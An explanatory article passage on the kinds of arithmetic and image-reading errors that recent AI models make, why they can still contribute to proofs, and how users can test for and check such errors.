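One type of error resembles GPT-4's preference for common answers. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. Another AI system labeled the errors, so the percentage is approximate. These errors suggest that models from late 2026 still sometimes follow a familiar pattern when a detail has changed.

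Arithmetic now seems a poor guide to where the best models fail. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, while most models did best on the mathematical and symbolic questions. People did worse on those questions (76% correct) than on image questions (84%). However, only three of the 136 families are plain arithmetic, and the test doesn't measure performance on sums of 75-digit numbers.

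The two kinds of error also respond differently to more reasoning. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its family score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on images it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. If one weakness caused both kinds of error, more reasoning should have helped with both. This is evidence against a shared cause, at least for this model.

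### Why the same models can do research mathematics

AI systems have also helped to prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Bie and colleagues point out that people learn arithmetic first and build advanced mathematics on it, so a mathematician who couldn't reliably add would be very unusual.

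Part of the explanation is that the two kinds of success have different standards. A model needs to find only one valid proof, and a proof checker can reject every failed attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. But if a model is right 99% of the time on an easy question and someone relies on it 100 times without checking, the chance that every answer is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

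The tasks also make different demands. A proof may need very little exact calculation with long numbers, and a model can leave that part to a program. Being able to choose a promising lemma doesn't help much with remembering a carry 40 digits into a sum. Even within addition, longer sums aren't always harder, since Bie and colleagues found that some models were occasionally better at them than at shorter ones.

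A model can therefore write useful proofs and still get some simple sums wrong. Anyone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often the model fails on that kind of question and whether anything will catch a mistake.

### What predictable errors allow

People can test for errors they can predict. A company that uses a model to compare doses or prices can test it on pairs such as 9.9 and 9.11, in both orders and with different wordings, instead of relying on a general mathematics score. It can also test the units and notations in its own documents, since Mistral Small 4 solved problems in one unit and failed the same problems in another.

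Knowing the type of error also helps in choosing a check. Casting out nines, an old check for addition, replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeating until one digit is left, and tests whether these digits add up correctly. For 142 + 253 the digits are 7 and 1, which make 8. The right answer, 395, also reduces to 8, but 495 reduces to 9, so the check exposes the false carry. It always detects a single digit that is off by one.

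Casting out nines misses many misalignments, because shifting a number one place to the left multiplies it by 10, which does not change its remainder when divided by 9. The misaligned total from the earlier example, 5679006, leaves a remainder of 6, as does the correct total, 679011. The check would also pass Mistral's answer of 3630 metres instead of 36.3. A rough estimate would catch the mistake in the sum, because neither number being added is anywhere near five million, but it would miss a wrong carry in the middle of a long number.

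A calculator or a short program is usually simpler than either check, but it can't help a model that chooses the wrong numbers or copies the result incorrectly. Długosz and colleagues cite work in which larger numbers often disrupted the models' reasoning as well as their arithmetic, so using a tool for the calculation might not be enough.

Training can correct a known error without removing its cause. It can overcorrect, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked version 9.9 above version 9.11. It may also teach the model only the answer to a famous question. Kelly and colleagues have kept 432 of their test's 544 questions private to make this kind of shortcut harder.

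Bie and colleagues doubt that developers can make general-purpose models reliable by correcting weaknesses one at a time, because developers can't anticipate every weakness. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* give this view some support, since a model that passes three versions of a question may still fail the fourth.

Written reasoning can also hide a weakness without removing it. Gemini 4 Carbon's near-perfect score on mathematical and symbolic questions depended on a high level of reasoning, and o1-preview's bias toward alphabetical order returned when the lists were harder. A developer who has corrected an error should therefore test the model on new numbers, on harder versions and at a low reasoning setting. An error that returns only in the last test may not matter to someone who always uses the highest setting, but it will matter to a company that lowers the setting to save money.
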